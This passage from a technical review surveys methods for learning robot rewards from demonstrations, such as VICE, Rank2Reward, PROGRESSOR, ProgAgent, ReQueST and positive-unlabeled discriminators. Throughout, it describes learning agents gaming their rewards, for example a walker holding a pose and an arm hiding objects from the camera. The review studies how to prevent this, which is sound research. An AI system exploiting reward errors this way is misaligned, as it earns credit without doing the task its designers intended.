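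Wang and Li's tasks offer little evidence for their conclusion that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought, because staying in the episode is either desirable or unavoidable in all of them. The experiments do show that a positive reward can be too high. The formula $e^D$ gives at least 1 even for steps that look nothing like the expert's, and training with it produced scores of about 0 on one of the three robots and 0.24 on another.

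Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also found that the two-signed reward did poorly on simplified Atari games. They think this is because the reward was mostly negative, which encouraged agents to end the game early. On robot tasks with fixed-length episodes, it did slightly better than GAIL's reward.

They then used a language model to search for a better formula. It proposed combinations of existing formulas, and the researchers kept those whose trained agents behaved most like the expert in a simplified Space Invaders. With $x = \log D - \log(1-D)$, the winner was

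$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\big[\tanh(x)+1\big]$$

where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is just $D$. The reward stays between 0 and 1 and falls almost to zero for steps that look nothing like the expert's. At $x=-2$, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour, it gives 0.002, while GAIL's formula gives 0.13. The new formula beat all the older ones on the games it hadn't seen during the search.

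The new reward improves on GAIL's formula, but it is still always positive. In the three-state example, it gives 0.25 for the first step and 0.53 for reaching the goal, so the agent earns more discounted reward by looping than by going to the goal whenever the discount factor is above about 0.79. If surviving longer helps in Space Invaders, the search couldn't have ruled out this problem.

The two sides of this disagreement mostly tested different kinds of tasks. In Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, the expert finishes in about ten steps, so some pressure to end the episode helps, but for a walking robot, ending early is a failure. The two-signed reward therefore reduces termination bias compared with $\log D$ but doesn't remove it. The remedies can also work together. Orsini and colleagues found that, with an absorbing state, the two-signed reward was best in every task where the demonstrations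 came from a trained agent.

### Episodes of equal length

Another remedy is to run every episode for the same number of steps, $T$, whatever happens. A constant reward $c$ then adds the same amount to every policy's return,

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

so neither looping nor stopping early can earn more of it. This also prevents the timing of endings from leaking information, though a discriminator can still rely on irrelevant details in the recordings.

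With fixed-length episodes, it is hard to decide what should happen after the task is over. A robot that has fallen can stay on the floor until time runs out, but a maze needs some rule for an agent that has already reached the goal. Dsouza notes that the available fixed-length environments leave the agent's possible actions unchanged, so it's unclear what the agent should do after reaching the goal. Chirra and colleagues also tried fixed lengths on the simplified Atari games, but dropped them because they made performance much worse.

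The demonstrations also need to be as long as the agent's episodes. In two of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, people stopped when they thought they had finished, while the agent always had to act for 200 steps. An agent that opened the door exactly as a person did would still have time left over, and no demonstration shows what to do with it, so matching the human behaviour exactly may be impossible. On these tasks $-\log(1-D)$ did better than the two-signed reward. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the Jensen–Shannon divergence caps the penalty for visiting states that the expert never visited.

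## How do auxiliary objectives use the agent's own failures?

A well-chosen formula and equal-length episodes remove incentives unrelated to the demonstrations, but a reward model trained only on expert videos still has no examples of failure.

Yang and colleagues plotted the resulting errors for the frame ranker in Rank2Reward in a two-dimensional maze with two walls. They trained the ranker on 20 demonstrations that ran from the top left to the bottom right. The ranker gave high scores to some areas that the expert never entered, and an agent that always moved towards a higher score wouldn't necessarily have reached the goal.

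An agent in training produces a lot of behaviour that the expert never showed, and at first nearly all of it fails. An auxiliary objective can treat these attempts as examples of what should score low. This needs no labelling, but it relies on the attempts being failures, which becomes less true as the agent improves.

### Success classifiers

A person can supply pictures of a finished task instead of demonstrating it. A classifier then estimates the probability that the robot's current camera image shows success, and the reward is the logarithm of this probability. The classifier also needs pictures of failure. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) warns that if someone collects these in advance, the policy can reach states unlike any in the training pictures and fool the classifier. A fixed set of failures prevents this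 only if it covers the entire state space.

An earlier method by several of the same researchers, variational inverse control with events (VICE), takes the failures from the agent's own experience. It uses the same form of discriminator as AIRL, but the positive examples are successful outcomes rather than whole demonstrations. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so the policy's recent behavior counts as failure.

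Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot photographs a clean kitchen to show what success looks like, and the robot discovers that a classifier gives it a success probability of 0.9 when it points its camera at a white wall. If we train the classifier to distinguish success pictures from an equal number of the robot's own pictures, and leave out AIRL's policy term, the best possible classifier has the same form as GAIL's best discriminator, with the success pictures in place of the expert's behaviour.

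The wall appears only among the robot's states, so its score falls to 0. If a fifth of the robot's states show a clean kitchen, and these vary in the same way as the owner's photographs, each clean-kitchen state scores $1/(1+0.2) = 0.83$. If all of the robot's states do, each scores 0.5. Real successes therefore lose some reward but still score higher than the wall.

This works only if the photographs cover the ways the robot succeeds. If they all show the kitchen in daylight and the robot finishes after dark, the dark, clean kitchen appears only among the negatives, so the classifier scores it the same way as the wall. This may be part of why VICE needs so many examples, usually around 50,000 when the observations are images, according to Singh and colleagues.

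They also changed VICE so that a physical robot could use it. The original method needed an action with every success example, but a photograph doesn't contain one, so their version fills in an action from the current policy. It also draws negative examples from all of the robot's stored experience instead of only the newest.

### Asking a person about the highest scores

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples by having the robot ask questions. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the state that the classifier has rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and the user says whether it is one. They found that asking about the states the classifier was least sure of didn't work very well. The questions are meant to remove false positives rather than make the classifier accurate everywhere, and only states rated as likely successes can be false positives.

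Used alone, this method (RAQ, for reinforcement learning with active queries) learns from only about 0.1% of what the robot experiences. It can be combined with VICE, which already treats all of the robot's states as failures, so a "no" answer adds nothing new but a "yes" adds an example of success. A single "yes" for the kitchen at night would add that kind of picture to the examples of success.

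The tests used a robot arm that saw only camera images. Each task came with 80 pictures of successful outcomes, and the user answered 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book. The table shows the trained robot's success rate over 10 trials.

| Task | Classifier trained in advance | VICE | RAQ | VICE with RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
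| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book into a gap on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Training took 1.5 to 4 hours per task, so the method is practical, but the results are weaker as evidence about reward hacking. In simulated versions of the experiment, a reward based on true success also failed in most runs on two of three tasks, opening a door and picking up a ball. An agent can't hack that reward, so it probably failed because the robot succeeded too rarely to learn from it. The classifier trained in advance may have failed partly for the same reason, and we can't determine from success rates alone how much of its failure was due to reward hacking.

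A classifier that jumps abruptly from "failure" to "success" gives the robot little guidance. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on blends of two pictures, a technique called mixup, in which an image that is 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7. In *REBOOT*, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) used VICE on a four-fingered robot hand that had to turn objects to a target angle. They found that stable training required both mixup and a penalty on how steeply the classifier's output changes. With 400 success pictures and about six hours of training, the hand learned to turn a three-pronged object to within 5 degrees of the target in 80% of trials.

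Treating old experience as failure also caused a problem for Hu and colleagues. They wanted to speed up learning by reusing data from other objects, but a classifier trained on the new object would have given nearly all of that data little or no reward. So they labeled each old recording with the reward from its own task's classifier and kept that reward fixed.

### Multiplying progress by resemblance

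A success classifier looks only for the finished state, so it may give a robot little guidance at the start of a long task. In Rank2Reward, the frame ranker gives guidance throughout, and the discriminator uses the agent's attempts to correct it. The sum that Yang and colleagues use as the reward is the logarithm of a product,

$$p(s)\left(\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

in which the first factor measures progress and the second measures resemblance to the expert.

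Suppose the ranker gives a progress score of 0.9 when the robot pulls a rug over the dirt and 0.95 when the floor is clean, with $\alpha = 1$. Before the classifier is trained, $D$ is 0.5 for both, so the second factor is 1 and the rug scores nearly as high as the clean floor. Once the robot has pulled the rug often enough for $D$ to fall to 0.01, the product for the rug is 0.009 and the reward is −4.7, compared with −0.05 for a clean floor that the robot visits as often as the expert does.

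Similarly, the classifier at first favoured the right half of the maze in general. As training went on, it separated the expert's route from the rest, and the product no longer had the ranker's false peaks.

On a physical robot arm, Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward with GAIL on six tasks. GAIL failed to learn three of them (pushing an object past an obstacle, opening a drawer and drawing) and left 60% of the objects on the table in a sweeping task, where Rank2Reward left none. Since GAIL amounts to the classifier without the ranker, this shows that progress information helps, but not whether the classifier prevents hacking. Testing that requires a comparison with the ranker alone, which was one of seven alternatives in their simulated experiments. Rank2Reward clearly beat all seven on four of eight tasks and did worse than the best of them on two.

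The frozen ranker still gives the rug 0.9, so the classifier has to outweigh that score. The classifier is also sensitive to changes in the background, and Yang and colleagues say this kind of adversarial training is hard to keep stable.

### Push-back

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, correct the progress model directly instead of adding a classifier. Their model looks at three frames, an initial one $o_i$, a current one $o_j$ and a goal $o_g$, and predicts how far along the current frame is. In an expert video the right answer is the frame's relative position,

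$$\delta = \frac{|j-i|}{|g-i|}$$

so frame 30 is halfway between frames 10 and 50. Because the goal is an input, one model can serve many tasks, while Rank2Reward needs a new one for each.

Camera movement and repeated motions make progress hard to judge, so the model predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ rather than a single number. The expert loss compares this prediction with a narrow distribution around the right answer:

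$$L_{\text{expert}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\delta,\, s^2)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\big), \qquad s = \max\!\Big(\frac{1}{|g-i|},\,\epsilon\Big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that stops the target from becoming too narrow. The policy's reward is $\mu - 0.4\,H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted distribution, so the agent earns less where the model is unsure.

For the agent's own attempts there is no right answer. *Push-back* makes one up by taking the model's current prediction and shrinking it:

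$$L_{\text{push}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\beta\mu_{\text{now}},\, 1/|g-i|^2)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\big), \qquad \beta = 0.9$$

Here $\mu_{\text{now}}$ is the current prediction, which the update treats as a fixed number. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train the progress model on expert videos.
2. Let the policy act, and store what it does.
3. At regular intervals, train the model on expert frames with the expert loss and on frames from the agent's recent attempts with the push-back loss.
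4. Train the policy on the updated reward, and return to step 2.

Ayalew and colleagues tested this on six simulated robot arm tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task and five runs per method. PROGRESSOR did better than GAIL, Rank2Reward and a third method on most tasks. On opening a drawer and hammering, it exceeded their final rewards within the first tenth of the training budget.

Ayalew and colleagues also ran PROGRESSOR without push-back. Push-back helped considerably across the tasks, most of all in door opening and hammering. The version without it still beat all three other methods at opening a drawer and reaching for a target, so part of PROGRESSOR's advantage comes from the progress model itself. Push-back seems to have done harm on the reaching task, where the agent's return fell during training, but fell less without push-back. They suspect that the agent had mastered the task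 after a tenth of the training, and that push-back then penalised behaviour that closely resembled the expert's.

Their experiments on a physical robot don't test push-back, because the robot learned from a fixed set of recordings with a frozen reward model.

### Why good attempts lose reward too

A little arithmetic supports their suspicion. Suppose the model gives the robot's rug trick a progress of 0.8. If each update fits its target exactly and nothing resists, the prediction after ten updates is

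$$0.8 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.28$$

The push-back loss lowers the predictions for recent attempts whether or not they succeeded. The prediction for a floor that the robot has actually cleaned falls from 1.0 to 0.35 after the same ten updates. The clean floor still scores higher than the rug, but the gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.07. If the robot now stops using the trick and cleans properly, its recent attempts contain only clean floors. Ten more updates lower their prediction to 0.12, and the rug, still at 0.28, becomes the better choice again.

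The expert loss is what prevents this. When a frame from the agent's attempts looks just like one in the expert's videos, both losses act on the same prediction. Expert training pulls the mean towards the correct progress $\delta$ in proportion to $(\mu-\delta)/\sigma^2$, and push-back pulls it down in proportion to $(1-\beta)\mu/\sigma^2$. If the model sees the frame $n$ times in the agent's attempts for each time it sees it in the expert's videos, the two balance at

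$$\mu = \frac{\delta}{1+(1-\beta)\,n}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the clean floor's score settles at 0.91 when $n = 1$ and at 0.5 when $n = 10$. If $n$ is the same throughout the task, push-back shrinks the scores of all expert-like frames by the same factor, so later frames still score higher than earlier ones. With GAIL's discriminator, that difference disappears once the agent imitates perfectly, because the reward becomes the same everywhere.

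A success that doesn't look like the expert's gets no such support. If the robot cleans the rooms in a new order, the model's predicted progress can fall towards zero, just as it does for the rug. Positive-unlabeled learning addresses this problem directly by treating the agent's attempts as a mixture of successes and failures. Ayalew and colleagues suggest adjusting $\beta$ during training.

Push-back could also raise the reward for the agent's attempts. Its target is a narrow distribution, so fitting it makes the model more certain about those attempts, and the reward increases with certainty. The entropy of a normal distribution changes with the logarithm of $\sigma$, so dividing $\sigma$ by $k$ adds $0.4\log k$ to the reward. The ten updates that lower the rug's predicted progress by 0.52 would leave its reward unchanged if they also made $\sigma$ about 3.7 times smaller. Ayalew and colleagues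 don't report this happening, and it wouldn't matter if the model was already certain about these frames.

### Pulling predictions towards a broad prior

Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, a paper from March 2026, use the same kind of progress model for a robot that learns several tasks in a row. Their version of push-back doesn't shrink the current prediction step by step. It pulls every prediction on the agent's attempts towards one fixed distribution, or *prior*, with a mean of zero and a large spread:

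$$L_{\text{push}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2)\big), \qquad L = L_{\text{expert}} + w\,L_{\text{push}}$$

The model's prediction comes first in this KL divergence and second in PROGRESSOR's. A KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order matters. For two normal distributions,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m_1,s_1^2)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(m_2,s_2^2)\big) = \log\frac{s_2}{s_1} + \frac{s_1^2+(m_1-m_2)^2}{2s_2^2} - \frac12$$

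and the distance between the means counts relative to the spread of the second distribution. In PROGRESSOR this is the model's own $\sigma$, so push-back is strongest where the model is confident. For a prediction of 0.8, the pull on the mean is 8 if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 800 if $\sigma$ is 0.01. In ProgAgent the second distribution is the prior. With $\sigma_{\text{prior}} = 1$ and $w = 1$, the pull is 0.8 however confident the model is. Overconfidence has its own cost there through the first term, which grows as $\sigma$ shrinks and pushes the model to widen its prediction.

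| | PROGRESSOR | ProgAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the agent's attempts | 0.9 times the current prediction, narrow | zero, broad |
| Order in the KL divergence | target first, prediction second | prediction first, prior second |
| Downward pull on the mean | $(1-\beta)\mu/\sigma^2$ | $w\mu/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2$ |
| Where predictions end up if nothing resists | no progress, with certainty | no progress, with great uncertainty |
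| Reward for the policy | $\mu - 0.4H$ | change in $\mu$ from one step to the next |

Neither method makes full use of the uncertainty it models. PROGRESSOR's reward penalises uncertainty, but its push-back trains the model to be certain about the agent's attempts. ProgAgent trains the model to be uncertain about them, but its reward uses only the mean, so the uncertainty affects the policy at most indirectly.

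On frames that the agent shares with the expert, ProgAgent's weaker pull does less damage. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, the balance between the two losses is at

$$\mu = \frac{\delta}{1 + w\,\sigma^2/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}$$

which for $\sigma = 0.1$, $\sigma_{\text{prior}} = 1$ and $w = 1$ is 0.99 of the correct progress, compared with 0.91 in PROGRESSOR. The weaker pull would also take longer to correct a confident mistake. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the weight needs careful tuning for each set of tasks.

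The reward at each step is $\gamma\Phi(o_t) - \Phi(o_{t-1})$, where $\Phi$ is the predicted mean. This has the form of potential shaping, and Tan and colleagues say it therefore guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. That theorem is about adding shaping terms to a true reward. In ProgAgent there is no other task reward, and over an episode of $T$ steps the terms add up to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(o_T) - \Phi(o_0)$$

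if the model doesn't change in the meantime. With a fixed $T$, the agent's score depends only on how finished the task looks in the last frame. The theorem gives no protection against a last frame that merely looks finished, so ProgAgent relies on push-back for that.

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of removing push-back on one simulated task, closing a window. The agent had trained in turn on pressing a button, opening a door and closing the window. Without push-back, its success rate dropped substantially, both on the window and on average across the three tasks. They attribute this to false positives and reward hacking, but they measured only success, which poor guidance from the reward could also have lowered. With push-back, ProgAgent closed the window in 72.6% of attempts, compared with 61.7% for Rank2Reward. The two methods also differ in how they retain earlier tasks, so this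 gap is weak evidence of push-back's effect.

The paper also plots the model's predicted progress along an expert attempt, a successful attempt and a failed one. Predicted progress rose steadily in the first two and stayed low in the third, which the paper presents as confirmation that the reward avoids hacking. But a robot that fails with a low score hasn't hacked the reward. Hacking would appear as failed attempts with high scores, and one failed attempt, picked as an example of getting stuck, can't show that there are none. The abstract also mentions trials on real robots, but the experiments section covers only simulated tasks.

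### Correcting the reward before the robot acts

All of these methods need the agent to fail before the reward model can learn from it. This is a problem if the failure is driving off a cliff. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let the agent fail in imagination instead. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Record exploratory behaviour, and train a model of where episodes start and what each action leads to.
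2. Use this model to construct hypothetical behaviour $\tau$ that would be informative, by maximising $J(\tau) + \lambda\log p(\tau)$. The function $J$ measures how informative the behaviour is, $p$ is its probability under the model, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps it more realistic.
3. Ask a person to label each step of it as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels, and repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied with it.
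5. Let an agent plan its actions with the finished reward model.

Each round uses all four versions of $J$. The first favours behaviour on which four copies of the reward model disagree. The second favours behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to expose false positives. The third favours behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, so that the training data contain enough unsafe states, and the fourth favours behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. The second resembles RAQ, which also queries the highest-scoring states, but RAQ can query only states that the robot has reached.

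One test takes place in a square with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent starts in the lower left corner, near the goal and far from the trap. At test time it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap. The first demonstrations go up and to the right until they reach the goal, so the reward model at first rewarded going even further up and to the right. The first reward-maximising questions were therefore about the upper right corner. The user labelled those positions neutral, and after a few more questions the reward-maximising ones clustered inside the goal.

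Reddy and colleagues measured the false positive rate directly, as the share of neutral or unsafe states that the model classified as good. The model trained with ReQueST eventually made this mistake only rarely. It did significantly better than two alternatives in which the user labelled real behaviour from the training environment, produced either by an agent maximising the current reward or by random actions. ReQueST's model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The models trained with the alternatives recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

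These results are more direct than the success rates in the other experiments, because they show that errors in the reward itself fell. But the test was set up so that imagined behaviour would help. The alternatives rarely got near the trap during training, while ReQueST could query any point in the square. When the agent started in the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives, and sometimes worse. In a car racing game, however, it beat them without any such change between training and testing, mainly because its queries were more varied and included more unsafe driving.

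It's also unclear how much the questions aimed at reward hacking contributed. Reddy and colleagues left out each kind of question in turn. In the square, the reward model's accuracy suffered only when they left out the questions about disagreement, not when they left out those about the highest reward or either of the other kinds. In the racing game, the questions about the lowest reward mattered most. Different kinds of question can reveal the same mistake, so the questions about the highest reward may have been useful but replaceable.

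The users were simulated and always gave the correct label. A human user would have to interpret the imagined behaviour, which was hard in the racing game when $\lambda$ was low because the images became unrealistic. The experiments on that game therefore used only behaviour that was possible under the learned model. This restriction makes the questions easier to answer, but it also means they can never include a hack that the model can't simulate.

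The first step isn't always safe either, since a robot that explores at random to train its model can still drive off the cliff. Reddy and colleagues suggest training the model on safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead, or reusing one model for many tasks so that the robot takes the risk only once.

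## How can a discriminator be kept from punishing success and judging by irrelevant details?

Training a discriminator to treat an agent's attempts as examples of failure works well while the agent is failing. Once the agent starts to succeed, the discriminator still learns to label its successes "not expert". These false negatives give good behaviour too little reward, which is the opposite of the error behind reward hacking, where bad behaviour earns too much.

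### From dirty floors to lamplight

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner again records only in daylight, but now records whole demonstrations, and the robot practises in the evening under a lamp. At first, the discriminator can tell the robot's attempts from the demonstrations by the dirt on the floor or by the light. Once the robot cleans as well as its owner, only the light differs. A discriminator that relies on the light makes no mistakes, so the robot's reward is close to zero whether or not it cleans the floor.

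In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) call details like the light *spurious features*. They point out that the problem may be worse for robots than for the image generators that inspired this kind of training. A generator controls every pixel its discriminator receives, so it can learn to match the light, but a robot usually can't.

In an experiment in *SeMAIL* (2023), the expert and the agent controlled a simulated cheetah in front of different background videos. A discriminator that used the whole image put the probability that the agent's behaviour was the expert's near zero, so the agent got almost no useful reward. A discriminator that used only the cheetah's body put that probability close to 0.5.

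A discriminator can also judge by less obvious differences between recordings. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, tracked the scores from GAIL's discriminator while a simulated robot arm learned to lift a banana-shaped object. The discriminator kept scoring its training demonstrations highly, but its scores for other demonstrations by the same expert fell. It was memorising particular recordings, so even the expert would have received lower and lower rewards for a new attempt.

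### How much harm do false negatives do?

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". In a diagnostic they call *oracle filtering*, they used the true reward to remove the agent's successful episodes from the discriminator's training data, and changed nothing else. The agent never received the true reward.

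The table shows success rates with about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations per task, 1/64 of the number behavioural cloning needed to solve each task.

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object, given its location | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
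| Fake conditioning with a done detector | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Oracle filtering also guarantees that every remaining negative example is a real failure, which is useful information a learner wouldn't normally have. But the last row of the table shows that a learner can get most of the improvement, or an even larger one, without the true reward.

*Fake conditioning* pairs each of the agent's episodes with an instruction the agent wasn't following. An episode in which the agent put the green ball next to the red key is very unlikely to count as picking up a box, so labeling such pairs failures is nearly always correct. The *done detector* is a second discriminator that learns to tell complete demonstrations from ones that Żołna and colleagues cut short. The agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards.

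They also tried making all the negative examples by pairing the expert's demonstrations with the wrong instructions. This removed false negatives, but it also meant the discriminator was never trained on the agent's behaviour. On the hardest task, with all 250,000 demonstrations, the success rate was 53.1%, compared with 94.9% for plain GAIL. They think the agent exploited the discriminator's errors. Adding the done detector raised the success rate to 99.6%.

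Fake conditioning requires a choice of instructions. If a robot has only one task, its designer has to add others, with demonstrations for each.

### Treating attempts as a mixture

Xu and Denil's method works with a single task. They argue that the discriminator should separate successes from failures rather than the expert from the agent. The demonstrations are examples of success, and the agent's stored experience (its *buffer*) is an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. Learning a classifier from such data is called *positive-unlabeled* (PU) learning.

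Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the buffer $B$, and let $E$ be the demonstrations. Write $R^1$ for the discriminator's average loss on a set of examples if all of them count as successes, and $R^0$ for its average loss if all of them count as failures. With the usual logistic loss, an example contributes $-\log D$ to the first and $-\log(1-D)$ to the second. If someone had labelled the buffer, the discriminator could minimise

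$$\eta R^1(\text{successes}) + (1-\eta)R^0(\text{failures})$$

The demonstrations can stand in for the successes, but there are no labelled failures for the second term. However, the buffer's average loss is a weighted average over its two parts:

$$R^0(B) = \eta R^0(\text{successes}) + (1-\eta)R^0(\text{failures})$$

Substituting the demonstrations for the successes again and rearranging gives

$$(1-\eta)R^0(\text{failures}) = R^0(B) - \eta R^0(E)$$

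Everything on the right can be calculated without labels, as long as $\eta$ is known.

Suppose the cleaning robot's buffer holds ten rollouts, of which four end with a clean floor, so $\eta = 0.4$. The discriminator gives 0.9 to every clean floor, including the owner's, and 0.1 to every dirty one. Calling a clean floor a failure costs $-\log 0.1 = 2.303$, and calling a dirty one a failure costs $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$. The estimated loss on failures is then

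$$\frac{4\times 2.303 + 6\times 0.105}{10} - 0.4\times 2.303 = 0.984 - 0.921 = 0.063$$

This equals the $0.6 \times 0.105$ that the six dirty floors should contribute. GAIL would use the full 0.984 as the loss on the buffer, and nearly all of that loss comes from the discriminator correctly identifying the four successes.

The correction fails if the discriminator relies on the light instead. Suppose it gives 0.99 to every demonstration and 0.01 to all ten rollouts. The estimate becomes $0.010 - 0.4\times 4.605 = -1.83$, although a real average loss can't be negative. Because training minimises the loss, the correction on its own would push the discriminator to rely on the light.

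The *non-negative estimator* deals with this by limiting how low the second part can go:

$$\eta R^1(E) + \max\big(-\beta,\; R^0(B) - \eta R^0(E)\big)$$

Here $\beta \ge 0$ allows some slack for the noise in small batches of data. Once the estimate falls below $-\beta$, the discriminator gains nothing by lowering it further, and the training procedure takes a step that raises it again. That means giving the robot's rollouts higher scores or the demonstrations lower ones. (When the paper writes this formula out with logarithms, it appears to swap the demonstrations and the buffer.)

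In effect, the estimator pushes the discriminator to accept about 40% of the rollouts as successes, but it doesn't determine which ones. Xu and Denil acknowledge that this depends on which patterns the classifier tends to learn. A discriminator could still accept the four rollouts with the brightest lamp.

They also keep $\eta$ fixed, although the real share of successes changes during training. If eight of the ten rollouts succeed and $\eta$ is still 0.4, the correction cancels only half of the false negatives, and the best score for a clean floor falls to 0.5. If no rollouts succeed yet, the discriminator has to accept some failures to keep the estimate from going negative, and the robot can exploit these false positives.

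### Results with a simulated robot arm

Xu and Denil compared this method with GAIL on three simulated tasks, with five runs each. The discriminators saw only camera images. With every method, a two-legged walker learned to walk almost as well as the expert. When a robot arm had to lift the banana-shaped object, GAIL failed unless it trained on randomly altered images (such as ones with different crops and brightness). The non-negative method learned faster than this stronger version of GAIL and came close to the expert. In the hardest task, stacking one cube on another, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The non-negative method did much better but didn't match the expert.

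In the lifting task, the new discriminator accepted all the expert's demonstrations, including those it hadn't trained on, and rejected recorded failures. It also accepted more of the agent's rollouts as the policy improved. By the end it accepted about half, matching the chosen $\eta$ of 0.5. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the estimator pushes the share towards $\eta$.

The choice of $\eta$ mattered a lot, because the discriminator classified everything as a failure when $\eta$ was low and everything as a success when it was high. The best settings were 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Xu and Denil found these by search and left a principled way of choosing $\eta$ to later work, so anyone who can't measure true performance would have to guess.

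### Switching off a reward outside its data support

Xu and Denil's second use of the method guards against ordinary reward hacking. Here, a reward model $r(s)$ learns from states that already have reward labels, and its predictions may be far too high in other states. A discriminator learns which states resemble the labelled ones, and the agent receives

$$\hat r(s) = \begin{cases} r(s) & \text{if } D(s) > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

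The labelled states are the positive examples. The agent's experience is again an unlabelled mixture of states where the reward is reliable and states where it isn't. Treating all of that experience as unreliable would repeat GAIL's problem, because the discriminator would learn to reject familiar states just because the agent had visited them.

The predicted rewards must not be negative, or a reward of 0 would attract the agent to unfamiliar states. The method also removes the reward from successes that look unlike anything in the labelled data.

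The labelled data included failures because they came from policies at every stage of training, from random movement to expert behaviour. Policies trained on the plain reward model still exploited errors in it. The walker held a walking pose without moving. The lifting arm dropped the object while its gripper was outside the camera's view, and the reward stayed high. In the stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera. The discriminator reduced the reward in each of the examples shown.

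On the lifting task, Xu and Denil also compared the predicted rewards with the true ones. The plain model's predictions were much too high, and a discriminator that treated all of the agent's experience as negative made them much too low. The PU version had the smallest errors, so it did reduce the error that the agent was exploiting. Its policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

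Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models was less effective. It helped the walker at first, but performance soon fell because none of the models was reliable in the states the agent reached. In another lifting test, the other objects on the table had different shapes in the training data than in the agent's environment, so the discriminators could easily rely on this irrelevant detail. The PU versions again did better than their counterparts.

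### Limiting what the discriminator can use

Another approach leaves the labels alone and makes it harder for the discriminator to separate the two sides perfectly. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit the information that reaches it. An encoder turns each observation $x$ into a noisy summary $z$, and the discriminator sees only the summary. The average information that $z$ carries about $x$ has to stay below a limit $I_c$:

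$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(E(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\big] \le I_c$$

where $E(z\mid x)$ is the distribution of summaries for one observation and $r(z)$ is a fixed standard normal distribution. If the summary hardly depends on the observation, the divergence is close to zero. During training, the weight on this constraint rises when the encoder uses too much information and falls when it uses too little.

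With equal numbers of expert and agent examples, labelling all of them correctly takes one bit of information per example. A discriminator limited to less than one bit per example therefore can't label them all correctly, and at half a bit it must get at least 11% wrong. Its output then changes gradually between expert and agent behaviour, so an agent that becomes a little more like the expert can earn a little more reward. Peng and colleagues report that this method worked substantially better than earlier adversarial methods, including when a simulated character learned movements from video.

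A *gradient penalty*, which Kostrikov and colleagues used in Discriminator-Actor-Critic, limits how steeply the discriminator's raw score $f$ changes with its input. A common version adds

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\|\nabla_x f(x)\| - 1)^2\big]$$

to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength and $x$ is usually a blend of an expert and an agent observation. If the slope stays near 1, the scores of two images can differ by at most about the distance between them, so a discriminator can't base a large difference in score on a few slightly different pixels.

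The gradient penalty still allows the lamp's light to affect the score more than the open dust box does, because the light changes every pixel. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and changing each by 0.1 moves the image a distance of about 11. An open dust box that changes 150 of the numbers by 0.5 moves it only about 6. The information limit has a similar weakness, since the discriminator can use its half a bit to encode the light.

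Żołna and colleagues argued in 2019 that a stronger general-purpose regulariser could make the discriminator rely even more on an irrelevant feature if that feature is easier to use than a relevant one. Such regularisers can still help when the discriminator is memorising small details, and Orsini and colleagues' large comparison found that they matter most on harder tasks.

### Telling the discriminator what is irrelevant

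Task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL), the method in Żołna and colleagues' 2019 paper, requires some knowledge of which details are irrelevant. The designer picks two *constraining sets*, one of expert observations and one of agent observations, that differ only in irrelevant details. The first frames of each episode are a convenient choice because neither the expert nor the agent has done much of the task yet. In the cleaning example, both sets would show a dirty kitchen, one in daylight and one under a lamp.

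The discriminator maximises

$$G(\text{expert},\text{agent}) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\text{constraining sets})$$

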